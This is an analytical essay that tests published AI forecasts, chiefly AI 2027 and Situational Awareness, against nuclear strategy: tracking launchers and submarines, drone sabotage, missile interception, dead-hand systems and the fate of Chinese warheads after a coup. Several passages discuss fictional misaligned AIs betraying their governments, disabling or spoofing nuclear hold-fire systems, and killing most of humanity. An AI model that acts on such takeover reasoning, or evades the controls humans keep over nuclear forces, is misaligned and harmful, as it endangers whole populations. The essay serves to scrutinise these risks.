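The longer the gap between satellite passes, the larger the area in which a mobile launcher could be hiding. Radar satellites pass over a given region about every 30 minutes, in which time a launcher driving at 50 km an hour could get anywhere within 25 km, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. If the gap were one minute, the area would be about two square kilometres. Winter-Levy says most public studies assume that the attacker would bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads, so AI that narrowed the search could greatly reduce the number of warheads needed. The defender can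 enlarge the area by driving faster, since doubling the speed makes it four times as large.

Hiding the trucks is cheap too. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, and a layer of cloth blocks cameras. If 100 launchers each travel with nine convincing decoys, the attacker has 1,000 targets. Pimpale estimates that a defender could put up nets and tunnels within weeks or months, and describes what might follow:

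1. The attacker uses satellite lasers to detect exhaust fumes seeping out of the tunnels.
2. The defender seals and ventilates the tunnels, or switches to electric trucks.
3. The defender ends up with an expensive fixed network, much like the ones the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s.

Hiding launchers could become expensive, but the defender would still have its missiles. Pimpale accepts that many launchers would probably survive if the tunnels were finished before the attack. His case is much stronger if the attacker develops its satellites in secret, or strikes while the launchers are still parked at their bases.

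Military exercises offer a fair test of whether an intelligence agency can track mobile missile launchers, because the launchers leave their bases and later return. An agency that had followed each launcher throughout could predict which one would reach which gate, and when. If its predictions were right over many exercises, despite camouflage nets and decoys, the launchers would no longer be safe on the road.

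### Sabotage by small drones

The best real evidence for the drone attacks that Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* describe is Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields, using drones it had smuggled deep into Russia. Fearon and Winter-Levy both mention this attack, but in the defender's favor, since a state whose missiles could no longer get through might smuggle in nuclear bombs instead.

Silos are much tougher than parked bombers or launchers. According to pimpale, destroying one takes about 5 kilotons from a weapon that typically lands within 50 metres, or 0.3 kilotons (300 tonnes of TNT) from one that lands within 10 to 15 metres. A mouse-sized drone could carry only a few grams, so such drones would have to damage something outside the silo, such as an antenna or a power line, which crews might be able to repair or do without. The drones could not reach bombers already in the air.

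Using more drones makes the plan harder to keep secret. If a million are in place and each has a one in ten million chance of discovery on any day, the chance that somebody finds at least one is about 10% per day and 95% over a month. Pimpale similarly argues that a defender that finds one spy sensor disguised as a rock will probably search the whole route and find the others.

The attacker could reduce this risk by bringing the drones in just before the strike, as Ukraine did on a small scale. It would then have to smuggle them close to every important base at about the same time. This seems possible for a few dozen airfields and garrisons, so small drones could be a useful part of a disarming strike, though not enough on their own.

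A government could measure the danger by releasing harmless drones at its own bases without warning the guards. It would need to repeat the trial after the guards had put up nets and jammers, and check whether the silos could still have launched their missiles.

### Intercepting what is left

Existing American defences could not stop every warhead from a single British submarine, which carries about 40. pimpale reports that the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance to 96%, but the interceptors then run out after 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 is 63%.

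The more warheads a first strike destroys, the less effective the attacker's defence has to be. If the strike destroys 99% of China's 620 warheads, the defence has to stop about 98.3% of the rest to have a 90% chance that none gets through. If the strike destroys 90%, the defence has to stop 99.8% for the same chance.

Pimpale expects AI to cut the price of an interceptor missile from $70 million to about $3 million. He wants each interceptor to carry dozens of small kill vehicles, the parts that hit the warheads, and thinks such a system could stop 20 attacking missiles with 16 warheads each. If each kill vehicle has a 55% chance of success, stopping all 320 warheads with 90% confidence would take 11 shots at each warhead, or about 3,500 kill vehicles. At 20 kill vehicles per interceptor, that is only 176 interceptors, so his claim is plausible if the defence can recognise the warheads.

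Decoys are difficult to recognise because they behave like warheads in space, despite weighing little. Ten good decoys per warhead would raise the requirement to almost 39,000 kill vehicles. Pimpale suggests pushing each object slightly with a laser, which would move a light decoy but not a heavy warhead. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI could also help tell them apart, but only with reliable data on enemy decoys, and that rivals could deliberately make their own missile tests misleading.

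Hitting missiles just after launch avoids the decoys, but takes a huge number of interceptors in orbit, because most are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Pimpale assumes 10,000 interceptors for each missile fired from the same place, so the constellation of 100,000 that he prices at about $20 billion could stop ten missiles. A single submarine carries between ten and 20. His price also assumes very cheap rockets. At the current launch price he gives, putting 100,000 one-tonne interceptors into orbit would cost $160 billion, not counting the interceptors themselves. Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale's and Winter-Levy's figures are for different systems, but they are so far apart that neither is a safe basis for a forecast.

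The AI Frontiers article illustrates the general argument about cost with a missile that costs $1 million. The defence loses the arms race if each interceptor costs $10 million, but wins if it costs $100,000. That difference is a hundredfold, while the article predicts that AI will cut costs about tenfold, which would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's.

Even a tenfold cost reduction looks optimistic given the article's own evidence from two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and administration make up 50% to 70% of their spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from materials, parts and factory work. Pimpale argues that parts would get cheaper too, because their prices include a lot of engineering. An instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing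 can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost a few thousand.

A perfect shield against missiles would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans by itself. Fearon asks why a country that can't keep out smuggled drugs should expect to keep out small nuclear devices. Pimpale considers Poseidon the least credible threat, because nobody has confirmed that it works and a first strike should destroy most of the submarines that launch it. Smuggled bombs are harder to dismiss, especially if the country being disarmed had years to place them.

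The claim about interception is the easiest of the four to test in public. A convincing trial would involve firing dozens of missiles at once, with decoys that a separate team had designed and kept secret. The price of the thousandth interceptor would show whether the cost argument was right.

### Faster research and slower construction

*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. Before the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines first deployed, the science would already be 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's life.

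In a thought experiment, Pruet and colleagues assume that AI makes scientific research ten times faster, though they say there is still no sound way to predict how much AI will speed up science. Even then, a new sensor has to be built before it can find a submarine. If a sensor network normally takes ten years of research and five of construction, research that is ten times faster cuts the total from 15 years to six, a 2.5-fold speedup. Pruet and colleagues are watching AI-assisted research on superconductors, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

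Fearon thinks the delay between an idea and a working weapon will persist, because people have to agree on thousands of decisions about factories, training and tactics. Pimpale partly agrees. He is most uncertain about mass production, because much of what factory workers know has never been written down for an AI to learn.

The table compares the scenarios' dates with his.

| Forecast | AGI | Superintelligence | Mass production | Military effect |
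|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | No date; robots may add a few years | No date; early 2030s if the delay is a few years |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 2027 | December 2027 | A million robots a month by the end of 2028 | Many new weapons by 2029 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | 2027 | By June 2028 | Robot factories in the first half of 2028 | Small but advanced robot army by mid-2028 |
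| *AI 2040: Plan A* | By the mid-2030s | About 2040 | During the 2030s, under inspection | No date |
| Technical assessment (pimpale) | Not needed; AI automates much design work by the mid-2030s | Not needed | Within the two to five years after one country gains a large AI lead | Late 2030s |

The standalone takeover stories are missing from the table because their plots don't depend on disarming anybody by a particular date.

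*AI 2027* puts new weapons one to two years after superintelligence, while Pimpale allows two to five. Its AI is much more capable than the AI he assumes, so the estimates may be compatible. His starting date could be too late, given how much of Anthropic's code AI already writes. But *AI 2027* also requires factories to produce reliable sensors and interceptors at the first attempt.

Whether the attacker finishes in time also depends on how fast the defender can respond. Pimpale estimates that the attacker would need two to four years to build a network for finding submarines and three to five to build a missile defence, while the defender could deploy nets and decoys for mobile launchers in months. The defender could therefore protect its launchers well before the attacker was ready, if it noticed the preparations. Pimpale also estimates that new submarines would take at least five to seven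 years, even with AI doing nearly all the design work, so a fleet could remain vulnerable for several years. This is most worrying for Britain, which has only submarines, and for the United States, which has no mobile launchers. Russia and China could send more of their mobile launchers out on patrol.

However, Winter-Levy points out that rivals would see an ocean full of new sensors or a huge missile shield under construction, but might not see an AI suddenly get much better at interpreting data a country already collects. He thinks a very fast improvement could create a dangerous period. He still expects armed forces to need time for testing and changing their plans, and leaders to hesitate to risk their own cities.

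*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, takes a middle position, arguing that nuclear weapons give a country time, which helps only if it can improve its own AI and protect its forces before that time runs out. The post says China probably could, which makes it doubtful that the United States could disarm it. Russia has almost no AI industry, so it might keep its missiles and still decline until its government collapsed, as the Soviet Union's did. Fearon would answer by pointing to North Korea. Both could be right, because a country's missiles can deter an invasion even while its economy falls behind.

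The best evidence on timing will come from ordinary military projects. The American radar satellites are due to launch in 2028, and the US government estimates that its Golden Dome missile defence will take three years. If AI helps such projects finish early and at a fraction of the expected price, Pimpale's two to five years will look realistic. If designs take only weeks but the equipment still arrives late, Fearon will have the better argument.

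## Nuclear questions the scenarios leave unanswered

A state that could find every submarine and stop every missile would still have to deal with an enemy that changes its plans, and with seven other nuclear-armed states. The table shows how far each scenario answers five nuclear questions. "Stated" means the scenario contains an answer, however short, "implied" means readers can infer one, and "absent" means there is none. "Not needed" means the plot doesn't depend on the answer.

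| Scenario | How does anyone find submarines and mobile launchers? | How does anyone stop missiles? | Does the rival change its nuclear posture? | What do other nuclear states do? | Who controls the warheads afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, disarming argument | Stated: better sensors | Stated: thousands of interceptors per missile | Absent | Implied: they accept nonproliferation rules | Absent |
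| AI 2027, race ending (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Stated for submarines: drones follow them. Implied for launchers: better intelligence analysis | Stated: new interceptors | Implied: AI takes over more military decisions | Implied: they watch "in horror" | Absent |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated: Russia hints at countermeasures | Absent |
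| Agent-4 and Deep-2 | Not needed | Not needed | Implied: Russia and China threaten nuclear use | Stated: several of them host Agent-4 | Implied: governments keep them |
| AI 2040: Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Not needed | Not needed | Implied: people keep control until about 2040 | Stated: they join the deal as observers | Stated: an aligned AI |

The table omits the stories about U3 and Sable because their AIs never confront nuclear forces. Among the other scenarios, those that predict a country will lose its arsenal describe sensors and interceptors in more detail than what the threatened government does.

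Kokotajlo and colleagues have a general answer to complaints about missing details. In Appendix L they compare forecasting a very capable AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. But they also say their project would have lost much of its value if they had just asserted that the AI would find a way to win. By that standard, they can't fill every gap by appealing to the AI's cleverness. They can still argue that a story has room for only so many details, which is a good defence when the missing detail wouldn't change the ending.

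### A threatened state changes its posture

A state's nuclear posture is how ready its weapons are and who can order their use. A government can change this posture much faster than it can build submarines, and each possible change protects against a different kind of attack.

Launch on warning protects silos from missiles that sensors can detect in flight. It would do nothing against Aschenbrenner's mouse-sized drones if they were already at the silos, or against undersea drones that sank every submarine at the same moment.

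Goldstein and Salib point out that, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a US nuclear launch. If an AI-guided drone killed the president, the United States might struggle to retaliate until it was clear who was in charge. The government could fix this by letting more people give the order, but then more people could start a nuclear war by mistake. If 20 commanders each had a one in 1,000 chance per year of launching without good reason, the chance of at least one such launch would be about 2% a year.

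Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet-era system. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, it is meant to bypass the normal chain of command and pass launch authority to lower levels after a nuclear strike has cut off the leadership. North Korea may want something more automatic. It announced in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". Some American analysts want the United States to have an AI-enabled "dead hand".

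The United States and China have both promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. But the Modern War Institute article cites Herbert Lin of Stanford, who finds that governments rarely define such promises precisely. It is often unclear whether the promises cover the assessment of early-warning data, which could determine what the humans believe.

Goldstein and Salib describe a fully automatic system that launches unless people send it a coded signal at regular intervals. If a signal is due every six hours, the government has to send 1,460 a year. Even if each has a one in 100,000 chance of failing to arrive, the system has about a 1.5% chance per year of starting a nuclear war by accident.

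In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes drones that "decapitate" a rival's nuclear forces. If the rival has a dead hand, an automatic system that launches if its leaders are killed, killing them would trigger retaliation. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that the attacker would first have to find and sabotage that system. It also argues that nuclear command networks have too many backups, such as satellites hardened against electromagnetic pulses, for a decapitation strike to prevent retaliation. The strike might delay the launch order by minutes or hours, which would help the attacker only if it used that time to destroy the remaining weapons. Aschenbrenner's claim therefore holds only if sensors, sabotage and interceptors can deal with the weapons themselves.

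Automatic retaliation could also help a weaker state in negotiations. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that contests between nuclear powers depend more on the "balance of nerves" than on who has the stronger economy or more weapons. A government with a dead hand doesn't need steady nerves, because it has given up the choice to back down. The system also has no human operators for an AI to talk out of retaliating, which Amodei fears might happen.

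Suppose China adopts launch on warning in February 2028 in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, when the President decides to race. He is counting on a deal before any war becomes nuclear, but Chinese leaders who received a warning would have only minutes to decide whether to launch. American hackers are attacking China's main AI site at the time, and a blackout or a sensor that stops reporting could look like the start of a disarming strike. If the risk of a mistaken launch is 1% a month, the chance of nuclear war before the treaty in July is about 5%. The published ending would still be more likely than not, but the President would be taking a larger risk than he thinks.

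In the race ending, the AIs advising both militaries could probably prevent a mistaken launch in 2028, but a dead hand might fire in 2030, when Consensus-1 kills most of humanity within hours. Perimeter might not react, because it was designed for a nuclear strike and a pandemic causes no explosions. But a system that needed regular signals to hold fire would launch when they stopped. Consensus-1 would have to disable every such system beforehand or send the signals itself. It has had at most about a year and a half to prepare, but AIs have been advising both militaries since 2028 and governments trust it, so the ending is probably still plausible.

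A superintelligence's foresight is a good defence here, because an AI that advises both governments would hear about a dead hand when they built it. Foresight is a weaker defence in the other two cases. Perimeter is Soviet technology, and Chinese leaders in AI 2027 are already worried in August 2027, eight months before anybody has superintelligence, so they could change their posture before one existed to foresee it. pimpale argues that the attacker's AI would find answers to the defender's countermeasures faster than the defender could invent new ones. This argument is good for tunnels and decoys, which the attacker can study for months, but weaker for a dead hand, because an attacker that misunderstood it would not get a second attempt.

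A threatened state might also change its nuclear posture too early. The Modern War Institute article describes how American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Nothing similar would reveal that a rival had built a superintelligence. A government that couldn't tell how much time it had left might put its missiles on hair-trigger alert years before it needed to and keep them there.

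### Bombs that need no missile

Torpedoes, stealth bombers and smuggled bombs could all get around a perfect missile defence. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a desperate state could also build a weapon to explode on its own territory. Its main example is a massive salted bomb, a nuclear bomb surrounded by a metal such as cobalt, which the explosion turns into long-lived radioactive dust. The wind would then carry the dust abroad.

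Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weaker state could hide a stockpile of nuclear weapons somewhere remote and threaten to cause nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate, by detonating it all at once. This version is less convincing, because the smoke in most nuclear winter studies comes from burning cities. A stockpile that exploded in a desert would probably cool the planet much less.

Either weapon would be hard to use as a threat. The dust from a salted bomb would fall most heavily on the country that set it off and its neighbours, so a rival might not believe any leader would do it. Connecting the bomb to a dead-hand system would make the threat more believable, but the system could set the bomb off by accident. The owner would also have to announce that the bomb existed, and the other side could then use its AI to look for it.

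In Aschenbrenner's deal, the United States is well ahead and offers China noninterference in return for accepting its rules. China's leaders could answer that they have buried a salted bomb under a mountain and that it will explode if their government falls. Thousands of interceptors per missile wouldn't help against a bomb that is never launched, and sabotage would have to work at a site with no outside connections. The United States would no longer have the "complete dominance" that Situational Awareness predicts, since it couldn't destroy China's government without suffering terrible damage itself.

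Even if China had a doomsday weapon such as a salted bomb, the United States would keep most of its other advantages. Goldstein and Salib observe that American nuclear weapons did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten America's existence. For the same reason, China could hardly make a believable threat to use a doomsday weapon if it lost a war over Taiwan or the South China Sea. The deal might also become more stable, because China could threaten severe retaliation if the United States broke its promise, instead of having to trust a promise that the United States could break without serious consequences.

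A misaligned AI would have much less to fear from such a weapon. One commenter on the post argues that an AI could accept the destruction of 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because it could restore lost copies from backups and rebuild. AI 2027's growth estimates support this. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the robot economy of 2028 would double in about a year even without human trading partners. At that rate, an economy reduced to 1% of its size would recover in less than seven years. Radioactive dust would mostly kill people, and Consensus-1 wants them out of the way. Leaving out doomsday weapons therefore doesn't make the race ending less plausible.

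Human leaders could also become harder to deter. The author's reply to the same commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* raises the concern that governments will depend less on their citizens once machines do the work. Leaders with good shelters might then take more risks with other people's lives. A doomsday weapon that threatened the population would be least useful against such a government.

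In the slowdown ending, the outcome depends on whether China's AI knows about the bomb. By the summer of 2028, DeepCent-2 advises the Chinese government and is ready to betray it. It could tell Safer-4 where the bomb was, or quietly arrange for it to fail, and the coup would then go ahead as written. If a few suspicious officials had built the bomb without using any AI, the plotters might not learn of it until it was too late, because even a superintelligence can't foresee a plan from information it doesn't have. This would take some luck, but a frightened government might take such a precaution.

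### Seven other arsenals

If the United States disarms China, seven other countries still have about 5,425 usable warheads between them, nearly nine times as many as China had. Russia has 4,400 of these, and Britain and France, which are American allies, have 515.

Russia would be involved from the first minutes, because American land-based missiles fired at China would pass over it, and its officers would have to decide very quickly whether Russia was the real target. The United States could avoid this by firing from submarines in the Pacific, or by relying on drones and sabotage, but it would still have to consider fallout. AI Frontiers notes that planners used to expect even a perfect disarming strike to kill tens of millions in the target country, and some of the fallout would cross its borders. pimpale thinks that more accurate missiles with very small warheads might reduce the deaths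 to tens of thousands. Such a strike would provoke neighbouring countries less, but leaders would also be more willing to order it.

After a successful strike, every other nuclear power would know that disarming works. Russia would have good reason to adopt the most dangerous posture it could, so an attacker that feared Russia would want to disarm both countries at once. If it had an independent 90% chance of success against each, it would have an 81% chance of disarming both. The real chance would probably be lower, because Russia has seven times as many warheads as the other target.

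Aschenbrenner writes about "an adversary's nuclear deterrent", and his argument works best if there is only one adversary. Suppose that in 2030 the United States has enough sensors and interceptors to counter China's arsenal but not Russia's. China would have to take the deal. Russia could refuse it and remain safe from invasion, so the United States would have superiority over every country but one. That may not last, since a Russia without its own AI would decline however many missiles it has, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*. The post considers the smaller nuclear states easier still to deal with, because they have fewer warheads and fewer kinds of launcher, and some depend on a larger neighbour, as North Korea does on China for coal and food. Aschenbrenner's ending is therefore plausible over many years, but he has a couple of years in mind.

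AI 2027 has Russia hint at "strategic countermeasures" in February 2028 but doesn't say what they would be. One possibility is a pact with China, since Russia has plenty of warheads but almost no AI, while China has good AI but far fewer warheads. Russia might declare that it would treat an attack on China as an attack on itself, and in return get Chinese AI to help protect its missiles. The US President would then be racing against two countries with about 5,020 usable warheads between them.

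The pact might frighten him into making a deal sooner. Or it could make the published ending easier to reach, since the misaligned DeepCent-2 would also be inside the Russian armed forces and could betray both governments. Without the pact, Russia's government would be harder to bring down than China's. China's government falls in 2030 because its own AI systems sabotage its response to the protests, and Russia may not rely on AI enough for that to work. The United States would have to use influence from outside. That might work, since Kokotajlo and colleagues write that by February 2028 Safer-3 could easily outdo the CIA at mass influence campaigns.

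North Korea is a more immediate danger. A drone-assisted coup in Pyongyang would closely resemble the attack on its command system described in North Korea's 2022 statement. The country has only about 60 warheads, but a few would be enough to destroy Seoul and Tokyo. The world government might still form after a nuclear strike, but the transition would not be bloodless.

A scenario cannot cover everything, and it is reasonable to leave out Israel, India and Pakistan because their absence changes little. Leaving out Russia is harder to justify. Kokotajlo and colleagues raise the Russian threat and then drop it, without explaining who controls Russia's 4,400 warheads under an American-controlled world government.

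### China's warheads after the coup

The account of a Chinese coup in 2030 has the same gap. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe protests, a coup and elections, but do not say who guards China's nuclear warheads while the government changes or who owns them afterwards. China had about 620 warheads in January 2026 and will probably have more by 2030.

Political control over nuclear weapons has been uncertain before. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left strategic warheads in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and the last of those outside Russia were not moved there until 1996. The breakup was mostly peaceful, and the officers in charge of the weapons had a recognised government in Moscow to obey.

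Chinese officers in 2030 would have to choose between the Party and a new government that had come to power with the help of foreign drones. If there were 20 sites with warheads and each garrison was 95% likely to accept the new government, the chance that all 20 would accept it is only 36%, rising to 82% if each was 99% likely. A garrison that refused might not be able to use its warheads, since China has traditionally stored most of them away from their missiles. But if China had adopted launch on warning in 2028, it would probably have given up this precaution, because missiles can't launch within minutes unless they are already fitted with warheads. The officers would then have weapons they could fire.

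In a rerun of the coup, the plotters would have to secure the warheads before the protests became uncontrollable. They are well placed to do so, because the superintelligences in both countries have been planning for years and by 2030 the treaty-bound Consensus-1 runs on most of China's chips. They could transfer unreliable officers, delay repairs to missiles, or have drones waiting outside the storage sites. The defence that a superintelligence would think of everything is fairly strong here, because it has time, information and physical control, so the coup probably succeeds.

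The consequences depend on who takes over the warheads. If China's elected government keeps them, it can refuse orders from the world government, and the "obvious US control" that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe becomes much weaker. If the United States takes them, it has disarmed its main rival without firing at it, though the Chinese public, which has just won its first free elections, might object. If Consensus-1 takes them, both countries depend on an AI whose first duty is to a treaty with secret terms.

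This choice bears directly on whether the American Oversight Committee would give up its control over AI or use it to end democracy. Appendix V discusses that question at some length but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The peaceful ending is possible either way, but a committee that controlled the AIs, its own country's warheads and China's would have no outside power left to restrain it, while one that faced a democratic China with several hundred working missiles would have to be more careful.

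### A data centre beside a nuclear power plant

China's main AI site in AI 2027 is at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, on the coast across the Yellow Sea from South Korea. By August 2027 it has the equivalent of 5 million of 2024's best chips and uses 4 gigawatts of electricity. The researchers are supposed to live there too. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in a footnote that DeepCent uses 60% of China's computing power at Tianwan and another 15% at other sites. Destroying Tianwan would therefore remove 80% of DeepCent's computing power, which explains why the Pentagon would want a plan to do it.

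The plan would be dangerous even if every bomb missed the reactors. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps decaying, and the pumps that cool it need electricity. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power, a tsunami disabled most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Bombs that destroyed the power lines and generators at Tianwan could also cause a meltdown.

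If the fuel melted and the containment buildings leaked, the most harmful substances to escape would include radioactive iodine and caesium. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so it is mainly a danger in the first weeks. Caesium-137 takes about 30 years to do the same and can make farmland unusable for decades. The amount released would depend on what the bombs hit, and the wind could carry it inland or towards South Korea, an American ally.

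If the President orders the strike in December 2027, when China has caught up, the missiles could hit the data halls and damage the backup generators. Even with the reactors shut down, a radioactive cloud could form over eastern China within days. Chinese leaders would then have to decide whether their promise never to use nuclear weapons first still applies after an attack that has contaminated their country. They would also know that another 40% of their computing power is intact and that the United States may attack again. Neither ending of AI 2027 would then be likely, because both depend on the two governments signing a treaty.

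But nobody orders the strike in either ending, so the omission doesn't damage the plot. The omitted risk may even help explain why nobody does, since a president whose advisers had described what could happen at Tianwan would have an excellent reason not to attack. China might have chosen the site partly for that reason. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres far from cities so that rivals can attack them with fewer casualties. Putting a data centre next to reactors does the opposite, since it makes an attack more harmful for everyone.

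Cyberattacks are harder to dismiss, because they do happen in the slowdown ending. Another footnote lists the site's power supply among the most promising targets. A hacker who cut the connection between the reactors and the data halls might cause only an orderly shutdown, but one who also got into the plant's safety systems could accidentally cause a meltdown. Safer-3 would presumably recognize this danger and recommend interfering with chip deliveries instead, so the story's omission of it is defensible as long as the Americans take that advice.
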